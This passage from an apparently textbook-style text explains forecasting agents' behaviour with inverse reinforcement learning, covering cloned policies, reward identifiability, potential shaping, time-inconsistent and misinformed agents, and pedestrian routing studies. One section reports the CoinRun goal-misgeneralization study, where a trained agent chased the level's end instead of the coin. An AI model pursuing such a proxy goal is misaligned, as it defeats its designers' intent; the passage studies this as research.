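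A forecaster with data from more than one setting can also check an assumption about a particular change. The walker's records from layouts A and B gave g = 1.21 and c = 0.21, but two unknowns can always be fitted exactly to two observations, so testing the model requires a third layout. With the café three blocks away and the doughnut shop one, the fitted model predicts that she will choose the café on 69 per cent of trips. If she chose it on 50 per cent, then either her preferences differ between layouts or the model has the wrong form, and either way its forecast for the new district would lose its support. If she chose it on 68 per cent, the forecaster would have some reason to trust the model for moderate changes in distance, but still none to trust it for a district with a different kind of food.

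### What goes wrong with a cloned policy

A clone learns from the states that the agent visited. In other states, its output depends on how the fitting method extrapolates, and there may be no nearby data to correct it. Even on a familiar map, a driver who always takes a sensible road leaves no record of what she would do after a wrong turn. A planner can still predict what she would do there, because it computes a value for every junction.

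The gap matters more in long forecasts, since a simulated trip uses each predicted action to produce the state for the next prediction. Let ε be the chance that the clone errs at a junction like those in its data, and T the number of junctions on the trip. If a mistake affected only the junction where it happened, the expected number of wrong predictions would be εT. In the worst case, a mistake takes the simulated driver onto roads that the data do not cover, and every later prediction is wrong too. A mistake at junction t then makes T − t + 1 predictions wrong, so the expected number of wrong predictions over the trip is at most εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T.

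With ε at 2 per cent, the expected number of wrong predictions in this worst case is 3.7 over 20 junctions and 12.8 over 40. If each mistake stays isolated, the expected numbers are 0.4 and 0.8. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) cites Ross and Bagnell's general result that a predictor with a test error of ε can accumulate errors of order εT² over T steps.

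Actual clones may do better than this. A simulated driver recovers if she wanders back to a familiar road, and a forecaster who watches the van and predicts only its next turn never feeds a mistake into the next prediction. Errors in agent models spread too. If the weight on tolls is wrong, the simulated driver may cross the wrong bridge, and all the junctions after it will be wrong. But the model can still plan a plausible route to her destination from the far bank.

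### A robot car that has to merge

Swamy and colleagues compared agent models with cloned policies in a driving simulation, where they knew exactly how the simulated human driver made decisions. A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so it has to move left. The human driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot can wait for the driver to pass and then merge, or it can merge in front and rely on the driver to slow down. Merging in front gives the robot a higher reward because it loses less time, but its planner will choose this only if it predicts that the driver will make room.

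At every step, the simulated driver plans five steps ahead, minimising a weighted sum of penalties for being near the other car, being near the edge of a lane, leaving the road, making slow progress, and accelerating or turning too hard. It also receives the robot's plan. The agent model, which the researchers call a "theory of mind", assumes exactly this planner and these penalties, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights.

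Its main rival was a neural network with three layers of 128 neurons. The network predicts the driver's next actions from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan, without assuming that the driver wants anything. The researchers trained it on three kinds of data:

- recordings of the driver near a robot that moved at constant speed, which the agent model also used
- recordings of the driver's responses to the robot's own attempts, with the network retrained after each round
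- an idealised mixture that added recordings of a robot already driving in the best possible way

Both the agent model and the networks began with practice data in which the driver was alone on the road. The researchers also tested a method that learns the robot's actions by trial and error, without predicting the driver. It needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others and still performed worse.

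Without further data, the agent model already did better than the networks. The two kinds of model predicted similar driving, but their predictions changed differently with the robot's plan. A network trained only on a lone driver predicted that the driver would continue whatever the robot did, so the robot waited. The agent model included a penalty for being close to another car. It applied that penalty to a situation absent from its data and predicted that the driver would yield.

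More data of the first kind improved the agent model but not the network. When the robot drove at constant speed, it affected the driver only mildly, and the network did not generalise from this to the stronger effect of a car cutting in. Retraining on the robot's own attempts did not help either, because the robot never tried to merge in front and so never collected an example of the driver making room. A network performed about as well as the agent model only when it was trained on the idealised mixture, with roughly ten times as much data, and even then the robot on average let the driver pass first. The results were similar when the researchers removed the limits on how sharply the cars could accelerate and turn.

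The tenfold gap comes from a comparison in which the agent model had the correct planner and features and only had to learn the weights. The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways that made the agent model's assumptions wrong.

| Altered driver | How it differs from the assumed planner |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | does not see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | swerves out of its lane if the robot angles even slightly towards it |
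| Myopic | plans one step ahead |
| Non-isotropic distance | minds a car in its own lane more than a car beside it |
| Bounded controls | has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | dislikes having another car in its blind spot |
| Panicking | has the same reduced limits, and stops if a car is less than two car-lengths behind |
| Aggressive | tries to stay in front of the robot |

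When the researchers trained the models from scratch on the altered drivers, the agent model again did better at first. With enough data, the networks caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. This is surprising, because a flexible network should eventually learn to predict a driver that the agent model cannot represent.

The researchers traced the result to the robot's own planner. They scored the models by the reward the robot earned, not by the accuracy of the predictions, and the robot planned only a short way ahead. With the aggressive driver, the agent model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front. Against the real driver, that merge was a poor choice over the few steps the robot considered but a good one over the whole drive. The agent model's mistake happened to offset the robot's short planning horizon. In another task, the same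 mistake could cause a crash. The researchers expect that a network with enough data of the right kind will usually do better eventually.

The choice of task also mattered. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind the driver to make it move out of the way, and almost any wrong prediction still led to the correct plan. The researchers designed the merging task so that the robot's influence on the driver would matter. An agent model is most useful in tasks like this.

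The last test was closest to forecasting in a new setting, although the driver changed and the road did not. The researchers ran models trained on the original driver against the altered drivers, without retraining. The agent model generally transferred better. Both approaches kept their performance with the blind-spot-protective and lane-prediction drivers, who behaved much like the original. The agent model did better with the aggressive, obstructed-view, myopic, panicking and bounded-controls drivers. With the last three, the robot earned even more than it had with the original driver. All three drove more slowly, which made it easier to merge in front of them. The networks predicted poorly because the altered drivers produced inputs unlike those in training. The agent model's predictions still led the robot to merge, but its higher score does not show how closely those predictions matched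 the drivers' behavior.

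## Can the observed choices settle what the agent would do elsewhere?

The forecaster could work out the lunchtime walker's preferences because the records covered two layouts. Suppose they had covered only layout A, where the café is one block further away than the doughnut shop and she picks it on 73 per cent of trips. That gives only one equation, g − c ≈ 0.99, for both her preference for the café's food (g) and her dislike of walking a block (c). A c of 0.21 fits if g is about 1.2, and a c of 1 fits equally well if g is about 2. In the new district, where the café is four blocks further away than the shop, the first pair gives the earlier forecast of 59 per cent and the second gives 12 per cent. Recording more trips in layout A would not show which pair is right, because both predict 73 per cent there.

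The *feasible set* contains all the rewards that explain the observed behaviour equally well under a given planner. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that these rewards can lead to different policies in a new setting. But sometimes they all lead to the same forecast for the setting in question, and then a forecaster does not need to know which one is the true reward.

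### Why a policy does not fix the reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the feasible set exactly for an agent that uses softmax choice with the log-sum value. They give the forecaster every advantage: the transition rule, the discount factor and the noise are known, and so is the exact probability of every action in every state. With the noise σ set to 1, the derivation takes three lines:

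log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The first line is the softmax rule, the second is the definition of Q, and the third combines them. E[V(s′)] is the average value of the states that may follow action a in state s. The observer can see π but not V, and Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function. If we choose any number for each state as V(s) and compute r from the third line, an agent with that reward will behave exactly as observed.

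We can check this by putting the computed r back into the log-sum rule. The value of state s is then log Σ exp(log π(a | s) + V(s)), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. When the discount factor is below 1, no other value function satisfies the rule, so the planner must arrive at the one we chose.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy fixes only n(k − 1) of these, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. On a map with 441 junctions, 441 numbers stay undetermined however long the tracker runs. One of these freedoms is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change any choice.

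An agent that never errs reveals even less about its reward, because its choices show only which action is best, while softmax frequencies also show how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues mention the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the same formula and then uses least squares to pick one reward from the feasible set. Such a rule gives the forecaster a single reward, but it adds no information about the agent.

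### Potential shaping

If two rewards in the feasible set have value functions that differ by D, the rewards themselves differ by D(s) − γ E[D(s′)]. Ng, Harada and Russell had studied changes of this form in 1999, for a different purpose. They wanted to know which bonuses could be added to a reward without changing the best policy. Their answer, known as *potential shaping*, is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

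where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on arriving in a state and pays Φ(s) on leaving one. Suppose there is no discounting and the market square has a potential of 5. A driver gains 5 points when she enters the square and loses 5 when she leaves, so passing through it adds nothing to her trip. Over a whole trip, all the payments cancel except those at the start and the destination, and these are the same for every route.

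A two-state example shows how shaping can make a forecast wrong. A taxi driver waits at one of two ranks, the station or the market. From either rank, the left-hand road leads to the station and the right-hand road to the market. She takes the right-hand road 71 per cent of the time from each rank. Her discount factor is 0.9, and the noise level in her choices is 1.

One explanation is that she prefers waiting at the market rank, where each period is worth 1 more to her than at the station. The market is one step ahead, so the right-hand road is worth 0.9 more than the left, and she takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)), or 71 per cent. Another is that she doesn't care where she waits but likes driving on the right-hand road, which is worth 0.9 to her each time. The second reward function equals the first plus a shaping term whose potential is 1 at the market and 0 at the station.

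The council then reverses the signs, so that the right-hand road leads to the station and the left-hand road to the market.

| | Prefers the market rank | Prefers the right-hand road |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the station, left / right | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 |
| Reward at the market, left / right | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.9 |
| Chance of going right, old signs | 71% | 71% |
| Chance of going right, new signs | 29% | 71% |

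Cao and colleagues point out that a shaping reward that depends on where the agent actually arrives preserves the best policies under every transition rule. If the forecaster had recorded the second reward as 0.9 for each arrival at the market, it would also have given 29 per cent after the change. The error comes from attaching the 0.9 to the right-hand road, which led to the market only under the old signs.

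*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes this as a reward entangled with the transition rule. Under the old signs, the observer cannot tell the two versions apart, because taking the right-hand road and arriving at the market always happen together.

### Forecasts that come out the same for every feasible reward

Economists who model repeated decisions have the same freedom in their payoffs, and they have usually removed it by assumption. For example, they might set a firm's payoff from staying out of a market to zero in every state. *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (2026) shows that, given the choice probabilities, the payoff of every other action is an affine function (a constant plus a linear term) of the payoff from this reference action, so setting one fixes the rest. The assumed zero may be wrong,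 so it matters whether the forecasts depend on it.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, reports that the assumption used to infer payoffs from observed choices does not bias the forecast if the new policy adds a known amount to payoffs. The assumption can bias the forecast substantially if the policy changes the transition probabilities or the discount factor. According to the survey, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues extended the analysis in 2021 to almost every kind of forecast that economists make with models of a single decision-maker.

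This follows from the formula for shaping. Any two feasible rewards differ by shaping under the present transition rule. If we add the same subsidy to both, their difference does not change, and since the transition rule is also the same, they still produce the same policy. If we change the transition rule, their difference again does not change, but it will usually not be a shaping under the new rule.

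For example, the taxi firm might pay the driver a bonus worth 0.5 units of reward to her each time she takes the left-hand road. Both explanations then predict that she will go right 60 per cent of the time. But if the forecaster knows only that the bonus is £2, he or she also needs to know how much a pound is worth to the driver in units of reward.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) gives published examples of several kinds of change. A college subsidy changes payoffs, more volatile demand changes transitions, and a study of medical treatment removed some of the patients' options. Two feasible rewards give the same forecast after an option is removed, as long as the remaining options still lead where they did, because the rewards still differ by the same shaping on those options.

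Closing a road is a change of this kind, so the forecast for the small street map did not need the walker's costs. Under the maximum-entropy planner, she takes A–B–E–F on 15.5 per cent of trips and A–D–E–F on 42.2 per cent. When the council closes the road from B to C, only these two routes are left, and they keep their ratio. The share of trips that start east is therefore 15.5 / (15.5 + 42.2), or 27 per cent, the same as the planner computed from her costs. This method does not work for a new road, because the records contain no trips along it.

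When several agents respond to one another, we may not be able to make a unique forecast even for a known subsidy. The survey describes a 2017 result by Kalouptsidi and her co-authors that shows this for dynamic games. A subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which for its rival is equivalent to a change in the transition rule.

So far we have treated the discount factor as known. If it is not, the model has one more unknown. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) counts 2JK equations and 2JK + J + 1 unknowns in a model with J states and K actions. The forecaster therefore needs at least J + 1 further restrictions, J to determine the payoffs and one to determine the discount factor.

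An unknown discount factor matters most when the new setting changes how long the agent has to wait. Suppose a driver accepts an extra job 71 per cent of the time when it brings her a bonus one period later. She may be patient, with γ = 0.9 and a bonus worth 1 to her, or impatient, with γ = 0.45 and a bonus worth 2. The discounted bonus is worth 0.9 in both cases. If the firm instead pays the bonus five periods later, the patient driver will accept 64 per cent of the time and the impatient one 51 per cent.

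### Restricting the form of the reward

In practice, forecasters remove most of the ambiguity by describing the reward with a few features. A model of the delivery driver with weights on minutes, tolls and turns has three unknowns instead of one for every road at every junction, and most potentials can't be written as a weighted sum of those three features. But the features have to vary separately. If every toll road in the north saved exactly ten minutes, the forecaster could not separate the effect of the toll on her behaviour from the effect of the time. The walker's single layout has the same problem, because the better food is always one block further away.

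Route choices can never reveal the weights of features that are themselves potentials, such as metres climbed minus metres descended. Every route between the same two points has the same total, so the driver's choice of route does not show whether she minds it. Not knowing the weight does not affect a forecast of her route between two given points in the south, but it would affect a forecast of which of two cafés a walker will choose if one is at the top of a hill.

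Another restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. In the taxi example, this rules out a liking for the right-hand road and leaves a preference of exactly 1 for the market. Fu and colleagues prove that if the transition rule meets a certain condition and the true reward is state-only, then a state-only reward that explains the observed behaviour will give the right policy under every other transition rule.

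Cao and colleagues give a precise version of the condition. They call two states linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some common state, and they require chains of links to connect all the states. A rectangular street grid fails this test if the walker has to move at every step. If the junctions are coloured like a chessboard, she alternates between black and white ones. We could then add c to the reward of every black junction and subtract c/γ from that of every white one without changing her behaviour. If she may also stand still, the two colours become linked and this ambiguity disappears.

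Fu and colleagues built this restriction into an algorithm called *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*. They trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's recorded steps from those of a simulated agent, and trained the agent to produce steps that the classifier would mistake for the expert's. The classifier scores each step with g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the reward for the state and h accounts for any shaping. When each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the reward and h the value function, each up to a constant. In their tests, the learned rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after the transition rule changed, whereas methods that ignored shaping failed. These tests measured how well an agent trained on the learned reward performed its task, which is less demanding than predicting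 each of the expert's choices.

Restricting rewards to states does harm when the true reward also depends on actions. If the taxi driver prefers the right-hand road itself, a state-only model will still fit her old behaviour perfectly, but it will then forecast 29 per cent where the true figure is 71. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rewards commonly depend on actions. Rewards for walking robots, for example, include a penalty for large movements. Redefining the state sometimes helps. If the state is the road a driver is on rather than the junction she has reached, a toll becomes a property of the state.

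The data can sometimes show that the restriction to state-only rewards is wrong. The taxi driver can reach the same two destinations from both ranks, so under any state-only reward she must go right equally often from each. If she went right 71 per cent of the time from the station and 60 per cent from the market, the forecaster would have to give up the state-only model. Equal rates would not prove the model correct, because a driver who likes the right-hand road would also produce them.

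### Observing the agent in several settings

Records from a second setting can also settle the question, without restricting the reward. The forecaster might also see the taxi driver's choices after the council has changed the signs. If she now takes the right-hand road 29 per cent of the time, she prefers the market, and if she still takes it 71 per cent of the time, she prefers the road. If she takes it 50 per cent of the time, she likes both, with a reward of 0.45 for the road and 0.5 for the market. Cao and colleagues show that choices in two settings determine the reward up to a constant if the settings' transition rules or discount factors differ in the right way.

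Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a check that a computer can run. The reward is the same in both settings, so the formula for r must give the same result in each:

log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s) = V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] − V₁(s) + γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)]

The forecaster knows the left-hand side. The right-hand side is linear in the unknown values V₁ and V₂, which are 2n numbers for n states. Each pair of state and action gives one equation. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The matrix depends only on the transition rules and discount factors, so a forecaster can check its rank before observing any behaviour.

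In 100 randomly generated pairs of settings with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where the two settings differed only in how often a move did not go as intended.

Rolland and colleagues prove that an agent's choices cannot identify its reward, however many settings we observe, if part of the state develops independently of what the agent does. For example, a driver may hate wet days, but nothing she does makes it rain less, so her choices don't reveal how much she hates them. Her dislike also won't affect her behaviour in any new district where she can't influence the weather.

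A forecaster therefore does not need to identify a unique reward. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which records from two settings determine behaviour in a third, which is that observing the agent in the third would add no information about the reward. They tested the condition on a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent about. After they had observed agents under four different winds, further settings added no information. The data still did not identify a unique reward, but they were enough to predict behaviour under new winds.

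They obtained a similar result with a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, and the observed settings had volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the two settings still determined the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6, fifteen times the higher observed value. When the researchers also described the reward as a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the same two settings determined the weights exactly. These results assume that the firm maximises the same reward in all three settings and plans in the way the researchers specified.

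A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second setting. Cao and colleagues analyse an agent whose reward stays the same over time but whose task ends at a known moment. On the last trip of her shift, the taxi driver gains nothing from reaching the better rank, so she will take each road half the time if she prefers the market, but will still take the right-hand road 71 per cent of the time if she prefers the road itself. A deadline identifies the whole reward only if the map lets the agent reach every state and vary how long it spends in each.

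### Settings that differ too little

The rank condition assumes that the forecaster knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how much depends on this assumption in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each period it spends in state 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

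In the first observed setting, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Any β above zero satisfies the rank condition. But the agent's actions have almost no effect in either setting, so it chooses between them almost at random. An agent with the opposite reward would do the same.

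With β = 0.01 and a noise of 1, the true agent chooses action 0 in state 0 49.8 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward chooses it 50.2 per cent of the time. A forecaster would need about fifty thousand observations of that state to tell the two agents apart reliably. In the new setting, state 0 always leads to state 1, where an agent can stay or leave. The true agent stays there 66 per cent of the time, while the agent with the opposite reward would stay 36 per cent of the time.

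Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two transition rules are, based on the angles between the sets of shapings each rule permits. They prove that a reward which nearly explains behaviour in two sufficiently different settings transfers to any transition rule. A reward learned in one setting transfers to small changes in its transition rule.

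They measure success by how much of its own reward the expert would lose if it followed the policy that the fitted reward produces. For a perfectly rational agent, a small loss would be weak evidence that a forecast is accurate, because two quite different routes can be almost equally good. For softmax agents, however, they show that the loss measures the distance between the expert's behaviour and the fitted policy's, so a small loss means that the forecast is close to what the agent would do.

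### Two goals that coincide throughout the data

The ambiguity so far has been about how reward is spread over states and actions. A more basic ambiguity arises when two possible goals are always in the same place. In a well-known example, Langosco and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles from left to right. They rewarded it for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far right end of the level.

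An observer of these levels could explain the agent's behaviour as an attempt to reach either the coin or the right-hand end. Both goals predict the same path in every training level, so more levels of the same type would not show which goal the agent has. The researchers then placed the coin elsewhere. The agent often ran past it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

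Assuming that the reward depends only on the state would not have helped the observer, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both properties of states. The two goals lead to different behavior only in levels where the coin is not at the end, and the training data included no such levels. Knowing the reward used in training would not have settled the question either, because a forecaster who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the agent would go to the coin.

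### When the forecast remains a range

If the feasible rewards disagree about a new setting, the forecaster can report all the forecasts they allow. Suppose the walker's records come only from layout A, but the forecaster is willing to assume that a block costs her between 0 and 0.5. The probability p that she chooses the café in the new district satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.99 − 3c,

so p lies between 38 and 73 per cent. This range would not narrow with more data from layout A. If the new district instead had the café three blocks away and the shop two, the extra distance would be one block, as in layout A, and the forecast would be 73 per cent for every value of c.

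Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, compute such ranges for markets with competing firms, where even one set of payoffs may allow several outcomes. They find every set of parameters that fits the data, then work out what each implies in the new setting. When they applied this to airlines' decisions to enter routes, the computation took less than an hour on an ordinary computer. Li (2026), in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, combines the two steps by treating the forecast as one more unknown. For the walker, this means listing the equations and limits for g, c and p together and keeping every p for which some g and c satisfy them all.

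The range of forecasts widens if the forecaster also doubts the softmax rule. Christensen and Connault (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* that an assumption about the hidden influences on choice is used twice, first to fit the preferences and then to produce the forecast. They mention that Norets and Tang (2014) had already found ranges of forecasts for repeated yes-or-no decisions without assuming a particular distribution for these influences.

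A posterior predictive forecast can hide this problem in a single average. If the prior gives equal weight to costs of 0.21 and 1, each with the value of g that fits layout A, the average forecast for the walker's new district is 35 per cent, and a million more trips in layout A would not change it. Kline and Tamer cite earlier work showing that a prior can keep its influence even with unlimited data. In layout B, she would choose the café on 77 per cent of trips under the first cost and 88 per cent under the second, so a few dozen trips there would begin to distinguish them.

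## What if the agent does not plan as the model assumes?

Most of the forecasts so far have assumed that we know how the agent plans. No short formula captures how real people plan, so any agent model has some *misspecification*, or mismatch with the real agent. It can occur in three places. The *decision procedure* may be wrong, as when the model assumes a steady planner and the agent gives in to temptation. The *beliefs* may be wrong, as when the model assumes a driver has a map that she doesn't have. Or the *reward* may lack a feature that the agent cares about.

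All three errors can go unnoticed in the recorded setting, because the fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the model matches the choices, and the weights then contain the error. The forecast survives if the error has the same effect in the new setting as in the old one. It fails if the new setting changes that effect. (The altered drivers in the merging simulation showed that a mismatch can even help by accident.)

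### A walker who gives in to temptation

Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. *Hyperbolic discounting* produces this reversal. It divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strong the discounting is. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent prefers the immediate $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day.

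Evans and colleagues build this into their softmax planner by adding the delay d:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

When the agent acts, d is 0. The two people on their way to the vegetarian café differ in how they predict their own next choice, a′. The one who ends up with a doughnut is *naive* and draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1). The one who takes the longer route is *sophisticated* and draws a′ from C(s′, 0), which is how she will choose when she gets there.

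Suppose a walker values a café meal at 10 and a doughnut at 5, k is 1, and she almost never makes random errors. From her office, the short road reaches the doughnut shop after three blocks and the café after five. A detour of six blocks reaches the café without passing the shop.

| | Value from the office | Value at the shop door |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 5/4 = 1.25 | 5 |
| Café by the short road | 10/6 = 1.67 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
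| Café by the detour | 10/7 = 1.43 | – |

A naive walker takes the short road because, from the office, going to the café that way looks best. At the door of the doughnut shop, she values a doughnut more than the café, so she goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees that she would do the same. She therefore takes the detour to the café, worth 1.43, rather than the short road to a doughnut, worth 1.25. If roadworks close the detour, she too ends up with a doughnut.

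No constant discount factor γ can produce this behaviour. The café by the short road would be worth 2γ² times as much as the doughnut whether she compared them at the office or at the shop door, so her ranking would not change on the way.

If roadworks close the detour on two days out of three, the sophisticated walker eats two doughnuts and one café lunch. Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips with the same pattern of choices, in which the agent took the detour to reach the café. The model put a probability of 0.59 (± 0.05) on the agent preferring the café, and a higher one when the prior made very noisy agents less likely. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. It had to explain the detour as a random error, so its predictions of later choices were very uncertain. Of fifty people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent chose the café as the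 agent's real preference.

The two models make different forecasts for a new district. Suppose the café and the doughnut shop there are each three blocks from the office, in opposite directions, so she passes no doughnut shop that could tempt her on the way to the café. With hyperbolic discounting, the café is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the doughnut 1.25, so the model forecasts the café on almost every trip, whether she is naive or sophisticated. A time-consistent softmax model that matches her record of two doughnuts in three trips forecasts a doughnut on 67 per cent of trips. A forecaster who has seen only those three trips should make a less certain forecast than either model. If the posterior probability that she prefers the café is 0.59, and every candidate agent goes to the place it prefers, the averaged forecast for the café is 59 per cent.

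The time-consistent model makes its worst predictions when it seems to fit the records best. If all the records came from days when the detour was closed, a strong taste for doughnuts would explain every trip. The model would then predict that the agent will get doughnuts in the new district, and it would be wrong nearly every day.

A false belief could also explain her detour. She might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such paths without telling them what the agent knew, people cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Their model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains such paths only within a narrow range of utilities. In the example above, a naive walker sets out for the café and ends up in the doughnut shop only if a doughnut is worth between 3.33 and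 6.67.

### A driver who does not know the map

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) separates the true transition rule from the one the agent assumes. It also separates how the agent turns observations into beliefs from how it turns beliefs into actions. A forecaster needs these distinctions to predict what someone who has just arrived in a place will do.

In the southern district, the delivery driver can take a main road, which takes 12 minutes, or a back lane that she has never tried. The lane goes through and takes 8 minutes, but she thinks it is equally likely to go through or to be a dead end, which would make the trip 20 minutes. She therefore expects the lane to take 14 minutes. If each minute reduces her reward by one unit and σ is 1, she takes the lane with a probability of 12 per cent. Once she has tried it, she knows that it goes through and takes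 it on 98 per cent of trips.

Suppose she first tries the lane only when softmax noise leads her there. The chance that she has not tried it before trip n is then 0.88 to the power n − 1. Averaging over whether she has tried it gives a forecast of 12 per cent for her first trip, 46 per cent for her fifth, 71 per cent for her tenth and 98 per cent for her fiftieth. A model with rational expectations forecasts 98 per cent from the first trip, so a test on her fiftieth trip would not reveal its errors on the early ones.

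The forecast also depends on whether she considers what she could learn by trying the lane. If she expects to make this trip fifty times, trying the lane on the first day is equally likely to save her 4 minutes on every trip or lose her 8 minutes once. The expected gain is 96 minutes, so a driver who thought ahead would try it at once. Evans and colleagues' formula for uncertain agents includes this gain because it averages over what the agent may observe next. The formula would therefore forecast the discovery too early for a driver who keeps to the roads she knows.

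A forecaster who fits a model to a newcomer's trips can make the opposite mistake. The lane is 4 minutes faster, yet she takes it only 12 per cent of the time. A model that assumes she knows the true map can match this only by giving her a dislike of back lanes worth 6 minutes. It fits her first trips exactly, but then forecasts that she will take any lane that saves 4 minutes only 12 per cent of the time, including lanes she knows well and takes 98 per cent of the time. The dates of the trips can reveal the error, because ignorance fades with experience and a real dislike of lanes would not.

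Some people also revise their beliefs badly. A driver who meets one traffic jam on the ring road and avoids it for a month has given too much weight to a single observation. Jarrett and colleagues allow for this kind of biased updating, so a forecaster need not conclude that she avoids the ring road because she dislikes it.

### Pedestrians who head towards their destination

The simplest models of walking assume that people want short routes. Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, using a year of phone tracking in Boston and San Francisco. They analysed about 355,000 walks by some 12,000 people. To exclude sightseeing and exercise, they had removed walks more than 80 per cent longer than the shortest route.

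People strayed further from the shortest route when their destination was further away. Random errors in judging the lengths of streets could explain that, but not why people took different routes out and back. A route has the same length in both directions, so if only length and random error mattered, it would be equally popular both ways. The researchers tested this on pairs of places that one person had walked between at least fifty times. They could reject equal popularity for 32 per cent of the pairs in Boston and 24 per cent in San Francisco, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance alone.

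In their alternative, the direction model, the cost of a street is its length times the angle between the street and a straight line to the destination. In one example, the shortest route is 935 metres long and the walker took one of 938 metres, but the angle-weighted costs are 516 for the shortest route and 400 for the walker's. When the destination was 150 metres away in a straight line, the direction model gave the actual route a higher probability than the length model did for 68 per cent of walks. At one kilometre the share was 53 per cent, so the advantage had nearly disappeared.

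A model that lacks a feature can fit its data well and still forecast wrongly. Suppose the café is three blocks east and one block north of the office, and each block is 100 metres long. Every direct route is 400 metres. With the angle measured at the start of each block, going north first gives a total of 125 and going north last gives 157. The walker prefers the lower total, so she goes out along the northern street. On the way back, the same rule favours going south first, so she comes home along the southern street. A forecaster with records of only the outward trips could fit them well by assuming she likes the northern street, but would then wrongly predict that she also takes it home.

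These data don't show why people behave like this. They may head towards the destination because they like to, because it saves thought, or because they know its direction but not the streets. Bongiorno and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that people switch to saving distance when the walk is long. Their models assume that walkers know the map accurately, so they did not test the effect of not knowing it. The explanations lead to different forecasts for a walker who starts to follow directions on her phone. She might still head straight towards her goal if she likes to, but she would stop if she did it only because she didn't know the streets.

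Whatever its cause, the habit looks similar on Boston's irregular streets and San Francisco's grid. The noise level that best fitted the direction model was 0.44 in Boston and 0.42 in San Francisco.

### Can behaviour separate the planner from the reward?

Someone who eats a doughnut may like doughnuts or may have given in to temptation, and someone who never uses a lane may dislike it or not know it exists. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour cannot rule out any reward. They describe a person by a planner p and a reward R that together produce the policy π, so p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can output π whatever reward it receives.

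Such a planner is contrived, and one might hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They construct three contrived explanations of any policy π:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for every other action
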